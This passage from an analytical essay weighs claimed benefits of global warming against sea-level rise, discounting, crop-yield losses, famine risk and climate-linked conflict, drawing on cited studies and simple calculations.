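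If the whole world were one country, their formula would turn the 10% improvement into a gain of about 3% of income and the 11% deterioration into a loss of about 4%. The gain is the right figure if people settle wherever the land is best, and the loss is right if today's cities have lasting advantages that the land data miss. The more time people have, the more they can build elsewhere, which supports Friedman's view. But cities can outlast the reasons for their location. Henderson and colleagues give the example of Kolkata. An employee of the British East India Company chose its site somewhat arbitrarily, and three centuries of later decisions have kept the city there.

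For intermediate emissions, their estimated effect on world output in 2100 ranges from a 0.8% loss to a 0.6% gain, depending on which projection of economic growth they use. The poorer half of countries loses about 4% in both cases. These estimates leave out rising seas and most extreme weather. They are among the more favourable results for Friedman's view of land, but they suggest a world total near zero.

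### Seas that keep rising

Friedman compares a gain that people might need centuries to use with only one century of sea-level rise. Oceans and ice sheets respond slowly, so the sea will keep rising long after emissions stop. In *Multi-century global and regional sea-level rise commitments from cumulative greenhouse gas emissions*, Nauels, Nicholls and colleagues estimated how much higher the sea would be in 2300 than around 2005 if greenhouse gas emissions stopped at different dates. Each of their ranges has about a two-in-three chance of containing the true value.

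| Emissions stop after | Path similar to current policies | Very high emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.3 m (0.2–0.4) | 0.3 m (0.2–0.4) |
| 2050 | 0.6 m (0.4–0.9) | 0.8 m (0.5–1.2) |
| 2090 | 1.1 m (0.7–1.8) | 3.0 m (1.9–5.0) |

If emissions continue after 2090, the sea will rise further. Very high emissions could also have worse results than the table shows. ICCI's *Today's Emissions Choices Cause Stark Differences in Future Sea-Level Rise from Antarctica* (2025) describes a study that projected a rise of up to 6 metres by 2300 from Antarctica alone.

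Sea-level rise would eventually be larger still. Winkelmann, Garbe and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping tipping risks from Antarctic ice basins under global warming*, divided Antarctica into 18 basins and warmed a model of the ice sheet slowly enough for the ice to settle at each temperature. At 1–2°C of warming, West Antarctica eventually lost enough ice to raise the sea by about 2 metres. Parts of East Antarctica with enough ice to add about another 5 metres were at risk of becoming unstable at 2–5°C. The 4.4°C of warming behind Friedman's land estimate could therefore commit the world to several metres of sea-level rise, though it might take many centuries or even millennia.

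Friedman's rule is that the coast retreats 100 metres for each metre of sea-level rise, so a rise of 10 metres would flood only about 360,000 square kilometres. That rule comes from the US Atlantic coast, and river deltas are much flatter. Gordon McGranahan and colleagues calculated in 2007 that land less than 10 metres above the sea covers roughly 3 million square kilometres, about 2% of the world's land, and holds about a tenth of the world's people. The new northern land would still be larger than this area, but at its expected population density it would hold far fewer people.

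The comparison also changes for smaller rises, from a ratio of 500 to 1 when measured in land to roughly 1 to 1 when measured in people. Henderson and colleagues cite an estimate by Klaus Desmet and colleagues that rising seas would displace 0.79% of the world's population under RCP8.5. That would be about 65 million people today, compared with the 22 to 108 million who might live on the new land.

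#### The cost of moving more than once

In the same estimate, the loss from flooded land peaks at 0.71% of world GDP in 2151 and then shrinks, as Friedman's argument implies. But if the sea keeps rising, some communities will have to move again.

Suppose a coastal city earns $40 billion a year and has $100 billion of buildings and infrastructure. It has to move each time the sea rises 2 metres, and each move wastes $30 billion of property that was still usable. If the sea rises 1 metre per century, the city moves every 200 years, at an average cost of $150 million a year, or about 0.4% of its income. At 3 metres per century, it moves every 67 years and loses about 1.1% of its income a year on average.

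A wealthy city could afford to move repeatedly as the sea rises, so these moves need not ruin an economy. But the cost continues for as long as the sea keeps rising, instead of fading after the first few decades. Low-lying island countries have no higher ground to move to.

### If people burned all the fossil fuel

Friedman limits the claim about land to moderate warming because much greater warming is physically possible. Friedman cites an estimate that burning all known fossil fuel would cause almost 12°C of warming over about 2,000 years, melt Antarctica and raise the sea by about 50 metres. Carbon Brief's *Keep coal, gas and oil in the ground to save Antarctic ice* (2015) reports similar results for emissions of 10,000 billion tonnes of carbon, including a sea-level rise of about 3 metres per century for the first thousand years. That scenario is an outer limit rather than a forecast,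 since burning that much carbon would take about 900 years at today's rate of about 11 billion tonnes a year.

Friedman argues that even this would not be a catastrophe if people had a thousand years to adjust, because mammals lived on a planet that warm about 50 million years ago. But he concedes that substantial parts of the world would be too hot for humans. Sherwood and Huber found that 11–12°C of warming would make most of the places where people now live hotter than humans can tolerate. At some point before that, heat would replace cold as the main limit on where people can live, and further warming would shrink the habitable area.

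### The next ice age

Friedman complains that Nordhaus's estimates include unlikely disasters but leave out unlikely benefits, above all the chance that warming will prevent the next ice age. During the last ice age, ice covered most of Canada and much of northern Europe, so preventing another would be very valuable.

There is some evidence that people have already delayed the next ice age. *Glacial Inception in Marine Isotope Stage 19* describes a climate model run that combined the Earth's present orbit with the greenhouse gas levels that might exist if people had never added to them. Ice sheets start to grow where snow survives the summer. In this run, it did so on 9.9 million square kilometres of land, compared with 6.0 million in a run with pre-industrial gas levels, and the Arctic was almost 5°C colder.

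However, both of those runs had less greenhouse gas than the air contains now. If the small difference between them was enough to hold off an ice age, people had already held one off before they burned much coal. Other researchers think no ice age was due soon anyway. Andrey Ganopolski and colleagues estimated in 2016 that the present warm period would probably last another 50,000 years without human emissions, and that total emissions of 1,000–1,500 billion tonnes of carbon would delay the next ice age by at least 100,000 years. People have already emitted more than 700 billion tonnes.

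Either way, Friedman is right that a full account of past emissions should include this benefit. But the benefit is little reason to emit more, because any fossil fuel people leave in the ground would still be there if their descendants ever needed to warm the planet.

### What a later gain is worth today

Suppose Friedman is right that the losses come before the gains, and warming lowers income by 2% for 100 years and then raises it by 2% forever. Whether this is good overall depends on how much weight we give the later gain relative to the earlier loss.

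Economists use a discount rate, the percentage by which a dollar counts for less with each year of delay. At 3% a year, $100 received a century from now is worth about $5 today. But if income grows by 2% a year, then 2% of income is a larger sum each year, which offsets most of the discounting. What matters is the discount rate minus the growth rate, here about 1%. If this net rate is d, the total values are

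loss = 2% × (1 − e^(−100d)) / d

gain = 2% × e^(−100d) / d.

They are equal when e^(−100d) is one half, so d is about 0.7%. The table shows both as a percentage of one year's income today.

| Net discount rate | Value of the loss | Value of the later gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 190% | 1,810% |
| 0.5% | 157% | 243% |
| 0.7% | about 143% | about 143% |
| 1% | 126% | 74% |
| 2% | 86% | 14% |
| 3% | 63% | 3% |

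Economists have argued about the right rate for decades. If a 2% change in income matters equally to rich and poor generations (an η of 1), growth cancels out and the net rate reflects only a preference for earlier people over later ones. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government set that preference at 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. At that rate, the later gain is worth more than nine times the loss. If an economist instead uses a 5% market return as the discount rate and expects 2% growth, the net rate is 3% and the gain almost disappears. A low discount rate usually strengthens the case for cutting emissions, but it would weaken that case if the long-run effect of warming were a gain.

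The break-even rate also depends on the size of the gain and the length of the transition. If a loss L lasts T years before a permanent gain G, the two cancel at a net rate of

d = ln(1 + G/L) / T.

If rising seas made the 2% loss last 200 years, the break-even rate would fall from 0.7% to 0.35%. If the loss lasted 100 years but the later gain were only 1%, the break-even rate would be 0.4%.

Friedman himself distrusts calculations that run for centuries. *Critique of "Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2"* (Friedman, 2023) examines the estimate by Kevin Rennert and colleagues that an extra tonne of CO2 does $185 of harm by 2300. Deaths from heat account for $90 of this, farming for $84, energy for $9 and rising seas for $2. About two-thirds of the harm comes after 2100, and Friedman objects that the calculation mostly leaves out future progress in medicine and crop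 technology.

That is a reasonable objection, but it also applies to distant gains, since nobody knows what a slightly warmer Siberia will be worth in 2300. Technology that makes cold places comfortable reduces the benefit of warming, just as technology that protects people from heat reduces the harm.

### A slowdown or a collapse on the way

Even slightly slower growth could cancel or outweigh a permanent gain of 2%. If warming reduced growth by only 0.02 percentage points a year for a century, output would end up 2% lower. If it reduced growth by 0.1 points, output would end up almost 10% lower and would stay there unless growth later sped up to compensate. The evidence for lasting growth effects is weak, but economic records are far too imprecise to rule out a slowdown this small.

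The risk of a severe economic contraction could also outweigh the 2% gain. An 8% chance of output falling permanently 25% below its baseline would be an expected loss of 2%, as large as the gain. If the contraction permanently halved output, a 4% chance would be enough.

Recovery makes a large difference. If the contraction instead began in 50 years, lasted 30 years and ended with output back on its old path, it would need a probability of about 30% to cancel the later gain at a net discount rate of 0.7%. This comparison excludes deaths caused by the contraction and the 2% loss during the first century. That loss alone cancels the gain at this discount rate, so any chance of a contraction would make the total negative.

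## Crop yields and the risk of mass hunger

Farming produces only about 5% of world output, so at today's prices a 10% smaller harvest would reduce GDP by about half a percent. That figure greatly understates the danger, because people can't do without food and will give up almost anything else to buy it. A failed harvest can also harm people within months, while most effects of warming take decades.

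### How heat, drought and carbon dioxide affect crops

Heat does the most harm while plants are flowering and filling their grain. *Needs and opportunities to future-proof crops and the use of crop systems* (Long, 2025) gives 15°C as the best average temperature for wheat to fill its grain. Each degree above that lowers the yield by about 6%, mainly because the plant ripens sooner, leaving less time for the grain to fill. Rice loses about 10% for each degree above 25°C and yields nothing at 35°C. Maize pollen also starts to fail at about 35°C.

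Hot air also dries out crops, because it can hold more water vapour and so draws more from leaves and soil. *Global Synthesis of Drought Effects on Maize and Wheat Production* combines the results of experiments and finds that about 40% less water reduced wheat yields by 20% and maize yields by 39%.

However, extra CO2 can help crops grow. Plants capture CO2 with an enzyme that also reacts with oxygen, which wastes energy. In wheat, rice and soybeans, more CO2 makes this wasteful reaction less common. Maize and sorghum already concentrate CO2 around the enzyme, so extra CO2 in the air does little to increase their photosynthesis. Ainsworth, Sanz-Saez and Leisner (2025), in *Crops and rising atmospheric CO2*, estimate that the rise in CO2 since 1960 has increased photosynthesis in bright light by about 35% in wheat, 18% in soybeans and 5% in maize. Extra CO2 also allows all these crops to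 narrow the pores in their leaves and lose less water, so even maize can benefit in a drought.

Extra CO2 raises crop yields by less than it raises photosynthesis. In 30 years of open-field trials, releasing CO2 over crops like wheat and rice raised their yields by about 18%, according to *Elevated CO2 and the hidden hunger crisis* (Raju, Kookal and colleagues, 2026). Xia, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *CO2 Fertilization in Plants from Physiological Mechanisms to Sustainable Deployment* that a plant without enough nitrogen, water or growing grains can't use all the extra sugar, so its photosynthesis slows again.

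The yield gain from extra CO2 is also unreliable. *Change in mineral composition and cooking quality in legumes* notes that in rice trials the gain fell from 16.7% to 10.1% when researchers warmed the field by 1–2°C. Of the five wheat sites in *Elevated CO2 has concurrent effects on leaf and grain metabolism*, only the American one had a significantly larger harvest under elevated CO2. In the simulations in *Diverging importance of drought stress for maize and winter wheat in Europe*, extra CO2 reduced average drought losses but did not offset the additional losses in the worst tenth of years.

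Grain grown in extra CO2 contains more starch and fewer nutrients. Ainsworth and colleagues report 10–15% less protein in wheat and rice, and 9.3% less zinc and 5.2% less iron in a broader group of crops. If the yield rises 18% and the zinc content falls 9.3%, a field produces about 7% more zinc, but someone who eats the same amount of bread gets 9.3% less. More than two billion people already don't get enough vitamins or minerals. Varieties differ widely in nutrient content, so plant breeders could probably recover some of the loss.

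### Harvests so far

Yields of five staple crops rose by 69–123% in the 50 years to 2023, even as the planet warmed, according to a study by David Lobell and Stefania Di Tommaso described in Dwyer (2025), *Global wheat yields would be ‘10%’ higher without climate change*. Changes in climate over that time left yields about 4% lower for maize, 8–12% lower for wheat and 12–14% lower for barley than they would otherwise have been. For these three crops, the losses probably exceeded the benefit of extra CO2. Soybeans and rice had a net gain of more than 4%.

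This counts against Tol's estimate that CO2 fertilisation has been the largest benefit of past climate change, at least for wheat and maize.

### The estimate by Hultgren and colleagues

Most projections assume that farmers adapt either perfectly or not at all. For *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation*, Andrew Hultgren and colleagues tried to measure how much farmers actually adapt. They collected yield data from 12,658 regions in 54 countries for wheat, maize, rice, soybeans, cassava and sorghum, which supply two-thirds of the world's crop calories.

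Nobody has a worldwide record of how farmers adapt, so Hultgren and colleagues inferred it from crop losses. Viglione (2025) explains in *Staple crops yields face ‘substantial losses’ in warming world* that if two regions with similar climates and yields suffer the same heat and one loses less, farmers in that region have probably adapted more. The researchers related these differences to income, irrigation and usual climate, then projected how each region's losses would change as it became richer and hotter.

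Hultgren and colleagues estimate that each degree of warming reduces crop output by 550 trillion kilocalories a year, or 4.4% of present production. They express this as 120 kilocalories per person per day, and Hultgren compares 3°C of warming to everyone giving up breakfast. The figure of 120 is only correct for a population of about 12.5 billion. For today's 8.2 billion people, the loss would be about 185 each. Neither number measures a cut in what people eat, since more than a third of crop calories go to animals and some become fuel.

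Under moderate emissions and without adaptation, crop yields in 2098 are 12.7% below the baseline. Adaptation and higher incomes reduce that loss to 11.2%. Under very high emissions, they offset about a third of the damage, but yields in 2100 are still 24% below the baseline. By 2050 the loss is about 8% in both emissions scenarios. Stanford University's *Climate change reduces crop yields worldwide even with adaptation* (2025) gives rice an even chance of a higher yield by the end of the century and the other staples a 70–90% chance of a lower one.

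The largest losses are in rich farming regions. With very high emissions, yields fall by up to 41% there, by 28% in the poorest regions and by around 18% in the regions in between. Farmers in mild climates choose the varieties with the highest yields, while farmers in hot ones already grow tougher plants that yield less. Under moderate emissions, adaptation reduces Africa's loss from 16% to 11.6% but North America's only from 21% to 20.8%.

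The estimate compares yields with those in a world where warming stopped in the early 2000s, as the journalist Niranjan explains, so part of the loss has already happened. It covers yields rather than total farmland, and leaves out any new fields in the north. The crop modeller Jyoti Singh told Viglione that a method built on past data can't cover every possible future.

#### Where crop models disagree

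Crop models simulate how a plant grows from day to day. *A global dataset for the projected impacts of climate change* pools their results and reports a median yield loss per degree of warming, without adaptation, of 7.1% for maize, 4.0% for soybeans, 3.7% for wheat and 2.3% for rice. But twelve recent crop models, run together under very high emissions, projected that late-century output would rise by 18% for wheat, fall by 24% for maize and barely change for rice and soybeans.

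Both methods therefore project large maize losses and disagree mainly about wheat. Hultgren and colleagues project losses of 15–40% in most major wheat regions under very high emissions. Wheat does better in the twelve models because CO2 is very high and warmth helps cold northern fields. Since wheat gained so little at most of the five trial sites, an 18% rise looks optimistic. However, these models keep today's farming methods, and ignoring changes in sowing dates and varieties can overstate the losses, according to *Global crop yields can be lifted by timely adaptation of growing periods*.

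### Less food or slower growth in food

A loss of 11% or even 24% against the baseline would not necessarily mean less food than today. Yields grew by about 1.1–1.6% a year over the past 50 years. The table shows food production per person in 2100 if cropland stays the same and the population grows by a quarter, roughly the UN projection.

| Annual yield growth without climate loss | No climate loss (today = 1) | 11% loss | 24% loss |
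|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.16 | 1.03 | 0.88 |
| 0.25% | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.73 |

Even a 24% loss leaves more food per person than today if yields keep growing by 1% a year. If they grow by only 0.5% a year, whether there is more food per person than today depends on emissions. The rate of technical progress matters more than the climate loss across most of this table, but nobody can guarantee that rate for 75 years.

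Demand will also grow faster than population. Long cites projections that the world will need 35–56% more food by 2050, an increase the original analysis measures from 2010. Much of it comes from people eating more meat and dairy as they get richer, so production could fall short of demand without anyone starving. Whether a shortfall caused starvation would depend on who could afford food.

### From a poor harvest to hunger

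When harvests fall short, the price has to rise until people use less grain or farmers grow more. As a rough rule,

price rise = shortfall / (response of buyers + response of farmers).

Michael Roberts and Wolfram Schlenker estimated in 2013 that a 1% rise in the price of staple crops reduces the calories people buy from them by about 0.05% and increases production by about 0.1%. A lasting 5% shortfall would therefore raise prices by about a third (5 / 0.15). Farmers can't respond until the next harvest, so in the first months the same shortfall could double the price unless traders release stocks.

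If food prices rose by half, a family that lives on $5 a day and spends $3 of it on food would have to spend $4.50 to buy the same food, leaving 50 cents for everything else instead of $2. A family that spends a tenth of its income on food would hardly have to change its diet.

The food price rise of 2007–08 shows how governments can make a shortage worse. World wheat output had fallen by about 4% in 2006, partly because of drought in Australia. Grain stocks were low, oil was expensive, and American distillers were turning about a quarter of the country's maize into fuel. The 2007 rice harvest was a record, but India restricted exports that October, Vietnam and others followed, and importers such as the Philippines rushed to buy. The price of Thai rice had roughly tripled by spring 2008. It began to fall after news that Japan might release rice from its stocks.

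Will Martin and Kym Anderson later calculated that governments' attempts to shield their own consumers caused about 45% of the rise in rice prices and 30% of the rise in wheat prices. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization first estimated that the number of hungry people had passed one billion by 2009, but it removed most of the increase when it revised its figures. Incomes had grown quickly in several large countries, and export bans had kept food cheap in some of them while raising prices in importing countries.

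Famine can occur with an even smaller shortfall. The economist Amartya Sen calculated that Bengal's food supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years. Up to three million people died, many of them rural labourers whose wages had not kept up with wartime prices. War also blocks food deliveries and destroys incomes directly.

### Several failed harvests at once

One region's poor harvest usually has little effect worldwide, because traders can draw on stocks or buy elsewhere. The danger is greater when harvests fail in several major regions at once. ClimateChangePost's *Risk of food production failures in different global breadbaskets* puts the main regions' share of world production at 56% for wheat and maize, 73% for soybeans and 38% for rice.

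Michelle Tigchelaar and colleagues estimated the chance that the four largest maize exporters would all have poor harvests in the same year. PRI (2018) reports it as about zero today, 7% with 2°C of warming and 86% with 4°C. The estimate counts any harvest more than 10% below the present average as poor, although PRI calls these failures "massive". If the United States, Brazil, Argentina and Ukraine each lost exactly 10%, the world would lose about 60 million tonnes of maize, or 2% of all grain.

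The 86% figure mostly reflects lower average yields. At 4°C of warming, a harvest that now counts as a failure would be normal, and farmers and traders could plan for it. The calculation also leaves out better crop varieties and other improvements. According to the study's abstract, reproduced by TABLE, yields would also vary more from year to year, and these improvements would not remove that problem.

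Other research gives higher odds because it defines a failure by bad weather rather than by lost grain. For maize, *Increasing risks of multiple breadbasket failure under 1.5 and 2 °C* puts the risk of simultaneous failures in several regions at 6% in the recent climate, 40% at 1.5°C and 54% at 2°C. But these odds mean little without the size of the loss, and the extra maize lost at 2°C compared with 1.5°C is under 3 million tonnes, about 0.3% of world output.

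#### How much the world could cover

The world harvests about 2.9 billion tonnes of grain a year. People eat about 1.2 billion tonnes of it and farm animals about 1.1 billion. The rest goes to fuel, seed, industry and waste. Stocks come to almost 900 million tonnes, but China holds more than half and might not sell. The table gives a rough estimate of what could replace lost grain without reducing the amount people eat.

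| Source | First year (million tonnes) | Each later year (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the stocks outside China | 200 | 0 |
| A fifth less grain for animals, minus the food value of lost meat and milk | 190 | 190 |
| Half of the grain used for fuel, minus the animal feed it also yields | 60 | 60 |
| **Total** | **450** | **250** |
| **Share of the world harvest** | **16%** | **9%** |

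Halving the grain fed to animals would raise the lasting loss of grain that the world could cover to about 19% of output. Since 1961, world grain output has never fallen by more than about 5% in one year. If all the main regions lost 20% of their wheat, maize and rice at the same time, the shortfall would be about 270 million tonnes, or 9% of world grain output. The world could cover that fairly easily for a year. If it lasted several years, people in rich countries would have to eat noticeably less meat.

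These amounts measure what is physically possible. A high price leads farmers to feed less grain to animals, but it also leaves poor people unable to afford enough food. Someone would have to pay for their food, and exporting countries would have to allow it to be exported.

#### A collapse of the Atlantic circulation

An AMOC collapse, which is unlikely before 2100, would make northern Europe colder and drier and would shift or weaken the rains that water crops in West Africa and India. The OECD estimated in 2021 that a collapse combined with 2.5°C of warming would roughly halve both the world's land suitable for wheat and its land suitable for maize. Paul Ritchie and colleagues calculated in 2020 that a collapse would cut the share of British land suitable for arable farming from 32% to 7% without irrigation.

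Losing half of the suitable land need not halve the harvest, because farmers don't use all of that land now and some could switch to hardier crops such as barley or potatoes. If Europe's grain harvest of about 290 million tonnes halved and India's, of about 350 million tonnes, fell by 15%, the world would lose about 200 million tonnes, or 7% of its harvest. That is within the lasting cover in the table, but it would add to the losses from warming and last longer than a bad year or two.

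The change would probably take decades, which would help. Even a 20% loss of world crop output spread evenly over 50 years would be about 0.45% a year, less than yields have recently been growing. But a more variable climate could make some years much worse.

### How likely a global famine is

In a 2022 review of the risk that climate change poses to humanity's survival, John Halstead concluded that food production per person would very probably be higher than today's even with 4°C of warming. Yields of some crops might fall together more often, but from a much higher average. Past growth in yields and the amount of grain now fed to animals both support his conclusion.

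Kemp and colleagues, who study global catastrophes, object that researchers have neglected how one disaster can set off others. Yield projections usually leave out export bans, bank failures and wars, and few include new pests and diseases. A drought in several regions could coincide with a war that closes ports or a shortage of fertiliser. The price of rice roughly tripled in 2007–08 although the rice harvest didn't fail, and government policies caused almost half of the rise.

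Halstead's conclusion is convincing for average harvests. Warming could cause famine on every continent only if it removed far more than the 9–19% of grain the world could replace year after year, or set off a political breakdown that stopped food from moving. The harvest estimates make a loss that large very unlikely this century. But they provide no way to calculate the chance of a political breakdown, so nobody can give a reliable probability of global famine.

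### Hunger in poor farming countries

Famine in particular countries is much more likely, because many poor families depend on both eating the food they grow and selling some of it. A failed harvest takes away both just as food prices rise. Hultgren and colleagues project that very high emissions would cut cassava yields in sub-Saharan Africa by 40%. Cassava is a small part of world trade but a staple for many of the poorest people.

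Farmers in the hottest places also have few examples of farming in hotter climates to follow. *The climate niche of Homo Sapiens* (2023) compares the climates in which people grew crops in 5000 BC and in 2000, and finds that the range expanded by about 1°C per thousand years. The planet now warms by 1°C in about 40 years. *Climate change threatens crop diversity at low latitudes* cites an estimate that by 2100 up to 30% of food crop production could be in climates where nobody now grows crops on a large scale.

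Projections of hunger differ widely. In 2022 the IPCC reported that climate change would put 8 to 80 million more people at risk of hunger in 2050, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Central America. *Global impacts of heat and water stress on food production* projects that between 556 million and 1.36 billion more people will face severe food insecurity by 2050. These larger numbers compare 2050 with 2020, rather than with a 2050 without climate change. They also come from a model in which world food production falls by 6–14% over those 30 years, although actual production has grown for decades.

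Long puts the number of hungry people at 541 million in 2017 and 731 million in 2023, and expects it to keep rising. But the UN's estimate for 2024 was lower, at about 673 million.

Estimates of deaths are much smaller than those numbers. The World Health Organization projected in 2014 that climate change would cause about 95,000 more child deaths a year from undernutrition by 2030. Marco Springmann and colleagues projected in 2016 that changes in diet under very high emissions would cause 529,000 more deaths in 2050 than in a world without climate change. Most of those deaths would come from eating less fruit and vegetables rather than from starvation. Better diets would prevent more deaths than that over the same period, so climate change would slow an improvement. Neither projection includes a sudden failure of several harvests.

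The IPCC's range of 8 to 80 million people at risk of hunger comes from two futures with similar warming. The figure is 8 million if poor countries grow quickly and trade freely and their families have fewer children. It is 80 million if those countries stay poor, their populations grow fast and governments restrict trade.

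## War and forced migration

War can turn a poor harvest into a famine, and a large enough war could shrink the world economy regardless of harvests. Most estimates of climate damage do not include war.

Civil wars devastate countries but have little effect on world output. *Climate change and conflict*, by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, cites an estimate that a typical civil war shrinks a country's economy by 15%. Sub-Saharan Africa produces about 2% of world output, so if every country there lost 15% at once, world output would fall by only 0.3%. A war between major powers could do far more damage. Japan's output per person roughly halved in 1945 alone. Nearly all the research on climate and conflict covers civil wars and smaller clashes, so it is a poor guide to the danger of war between major powers.

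### Conflict within countries

In *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013) combined 60 studies of violence, ranging from assault to civil war. They left out studies that only compare different places, because places such as Norway and Nigeria differ in far more than climate. They also rejected results that hold income constant, because doing so hides any effect heat has on violence by making people poorer.

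They measured changes in climate in standard deviations of each place's own temperature or rainfall. About one year in six is more than one standard deviation hotter than average. The median estimate was that a change of one standard deviation towards heat or extreme rainfall increased conflict between groups by 14% and violence between individuals by 4%. The pooled effect of temperature on group conflict was an increase of about 10%. These increases are relative, so if a country has a 5% chance of civil war in a normal year, a 10% increase raises it to 5.5%.

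The estimate has since fallen by about half. *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025) draws on 47 studies of group conflict, up from 21, and its median estimate is 5% per standard deviation. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel project 4.9–9.8% more group conflict by 2050. Nina von Uexkull and Halvard Buhaug report 61 civil and interstate conflicts in 2024, the most on record, in *Climate change as a driver of armed conflict* (2026), a Joint Research Centre brief for the European Commission. An increase of 4.9–9.8% would add three to six conflicts to that total.

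#### The dispute over which studies to count

Buhaug and other conflict researchers objected that the studies in the 2013 review overlap too much to count as separate evidence. Most of the modern studies include African countries, and many cover the same decades. If 20 equally precise studies were independent, their average would be about 4.5 times as precise as a single study. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average would be only 1.4 times as precise. Overlap makes the result look more certain than it is, though it doesn't bias the average upwards.

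Hsiang and colleagues replied that the critique contained five errors. Buhaug and Nordkvelle (2014), in *Climate and conflict*, admitted a minor coding mistake but stood by their doubts about the method. The estimate later fell, which suggests that the first average was too high, but the link remained when the number of studies doubled.

Researchers may also look for climate effects mainly where there is already a war. Adams, Ide and colleagues (2018), in *Sampling bias in climate–conflict research*, found that the literature mentions countries with more than 1,000 battle deaths almost three times as often as other countries. *Reassessing Sampling Bias in Climate-Conflict Research* confirms that researchers choose countries partly for convenience, giving former British colonies extra attention, but also finds that they favour countries under more climate stress, which is a sensible reason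 to study them. The focus on countries at war leaves much less evidence about the many droughts that people get through peacefully.

#### What the experts agreed on

*Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019) drew on 11 experts from both sides, including Burke and Buhaug. Each gave an interview of six to eight hours, and the group then met for two days. Their best estimates were that climate had influenced 3–20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. Of 16 causes, they ranked poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and recent violence as the most influential. They ranked climate low and were more uncertain about it than about any other cause.

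They also estimated how often climate raises the risk substantially, meaning enough to cause severe and widespread harm.

| | Average estimate | Range across experts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of past conflicts | 5% | 0–15% |
| Probability with about 2°C of warming | 13% | – |
| Probability with about 4°C of warming | 26% | 10–50% |

The 26% is the probability that climate change makes conflict substantially more dangerous, not a forecast of 26% more wars. The experts did not estimate how many wars would follow. They assumed that societies stay as poor and as badly governed as they are now, so the risk could be lower if economies grow or higher if governments fail.

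#### The newest studies

*Drought impacts on armed conflict primarily explained by pre-existing conflict risk* (Michelini, 2025) examined droughts between 1991 and 2015 across eight world regions. It tested whether 66 features of a place, such as its economy, politics and population, changed the effect of drought on the number of people killed in armed conflict. Only the existing risk of conflict consistently changed that effect, and even then drought played a limited part.

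Tyler Bagwell and colleagues located more than 500 outbreaks of conflict between 1950 and 2023. They found that El Niño raises the risk of conflict mainly where it brings dry weather, with no credible link where it brings rain, according to Rice University's *Climate patterns may shape where violent conflict risks are amplified*. Coincidence is therefore less likely to explain the pattern, because a worldwide recession that happened to follow El Niño would affect wet and dry places alike.

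According to the Joint Research Centre brief, the evidence linking climate to conflict is more consistent for the course of existing conflicts than for new outbreaks, and stronger for local clashes than for major wars. Most of it comes from short spells of unusual weather, which the International Growth Centre, a research organisation, warns may be a poor guide to the effects of gradual change. Burke, Ferguson and colleagues report that studies covering longer periods tend to find larger effects, so people may not automatically adapt to slow change.

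### How a drought could lead to fighting

According to *Climate and Conflict* (Koubi, 2025), some researchers think scarcity of land and water leads directly to violence, while others call climate change a "threat multiplier" that works through the economy, farming and migration. The indirect routes have better support.

One way climate change can contribute to conflict is by lowering farm income. Vanden Eynde and Vargas explain that when farm earnings fall, people give up less by joining an armed group. Suppose a labourer earns $4 a day and a militia offers $3. If drought cuts the farm wage to $2, the militia pays more. But drought also leaves less to fight over and makes it harder to feed fighters, and Mach and colleagues note that scarcity sometimes leads people to cooperate.

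If bad weather causes conflict by lowering people's incomes, protecting those incomes should weaken the effect. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel describe several studies in which it did. After India's government guaranteed rural jobs, monsoon failures led to less rebel violence than before, and low rainfall caused less conflict in irrigated parts of Indonesia. In Mexico, cash payments to poor families weakened the link between heat and murder, but the link returned to its original strength within five years.

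A failed harvest can spread unrest to distant cities by raising food prices, since city residents buy nearly all their food. A weak state makes each of these problems worse because it can't pay for relief, and it may also lose tax revenue it needs for its police and army.

Heat may also make people more aggressive. In a laboratory experiment in Nairobi, people from politically excluded ethnic groups were more willing to harm other players in a game when the room was hot, even though their incomes had not changed. However, harming someone in a laboratory game is very different from fighting in a civil war.

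### The Syrian drought

Syria's civil war began in 2011 after a severe drought, and many people have called it a climate war. In that account, crops failed, farming families crowded into the cities, and the strain led to an uprising.

Hsiang and Burke (2025), in *Attributing excess conflict risk in Syria to anthropogenic climate change*, calculated how much climate change would have raised the risk if Syria had responded to drought like an average country. Their formula is roughly

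risk with drought / normal risk = 1 + 3.54% × (natural drought + human-caused drought).

Before Syria's civil war, winter rainfall in 2007–10 was 2.48 standard deviations below normal. An earlier study by Colin Kelley and colleagues attributed 1.08 of these to human-caused climate change, leaving 1.40 for natural variation. The natural part raised the risk of civil war by about 5%, and the human part raised it by a further 3.8%. After allowing for uncertainty, Hsiang and Burke put the increase in risk from the human part at about 3.6%, with a 90% range of 1.1–7.3%. If Syria already had a 10% chance of civil war, climate change would have added less than half a percentage point.

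The calculation leaves out the effect of unusual heat, so the true figure could be larger. A more basic limitation is that it applies a world average to Syria. It gives the extra risk someone could have expected in advance, but it can't show whether the drought helped cause this particular war.

The evidence that drought was a major cause of Syria's war is weak. Jan Selby and colleagues argued in 2017 that the widely repeated figure of 1.5 million people displaced by the drought had no sound basis, and that 40,000–60,000 families was more credible. They also pointed to other causes of rural hardship, such as cuts in fuel subsidies. Von Uexkull and Buhaug find little sign that drought or displacement did much to mobilise the protesters, whose demands were political. They argue that the brutality of the government's response set Syria apart from its neighbours more than its weather did. The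 drought hurt farmers, but calling the conflict a climate war greatly exaggerates the drought's role.

### War between great powers

The experts in Mach and colleagues' study considered only conflicts within countries, so their percentages don't apply to a war between nuclear powers. Such wars are too rare for a statistical estimate, and the Joint Research Centre brief assigns only "low confidence" to the claim that warming will make war between states more likely. The case for that claim rests on possible ways warming could lead to war and a few historical examples.

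Shared rivers are the most familiar way climate change could lead to war. Aaron Wolf and colleagues catalogued about 1,800 dealings between countries over shared water from 1948 to 1999. Two-thirds were cooperative, and none was a formal war over water. India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, signed a treaty on the Indus rivers in 1960 and kept to it through three wars. India suspended the treaty in April 2025 after a terrorist attack in Kashmir, and the two countries fought briefly the next month. The dispute over water was a result of the attack, not its cause. Still, melting glaciers and hotter growing seasons will make the rivers more valuable in dry months, and disagreements about them will be harder to settle without a working treaty.

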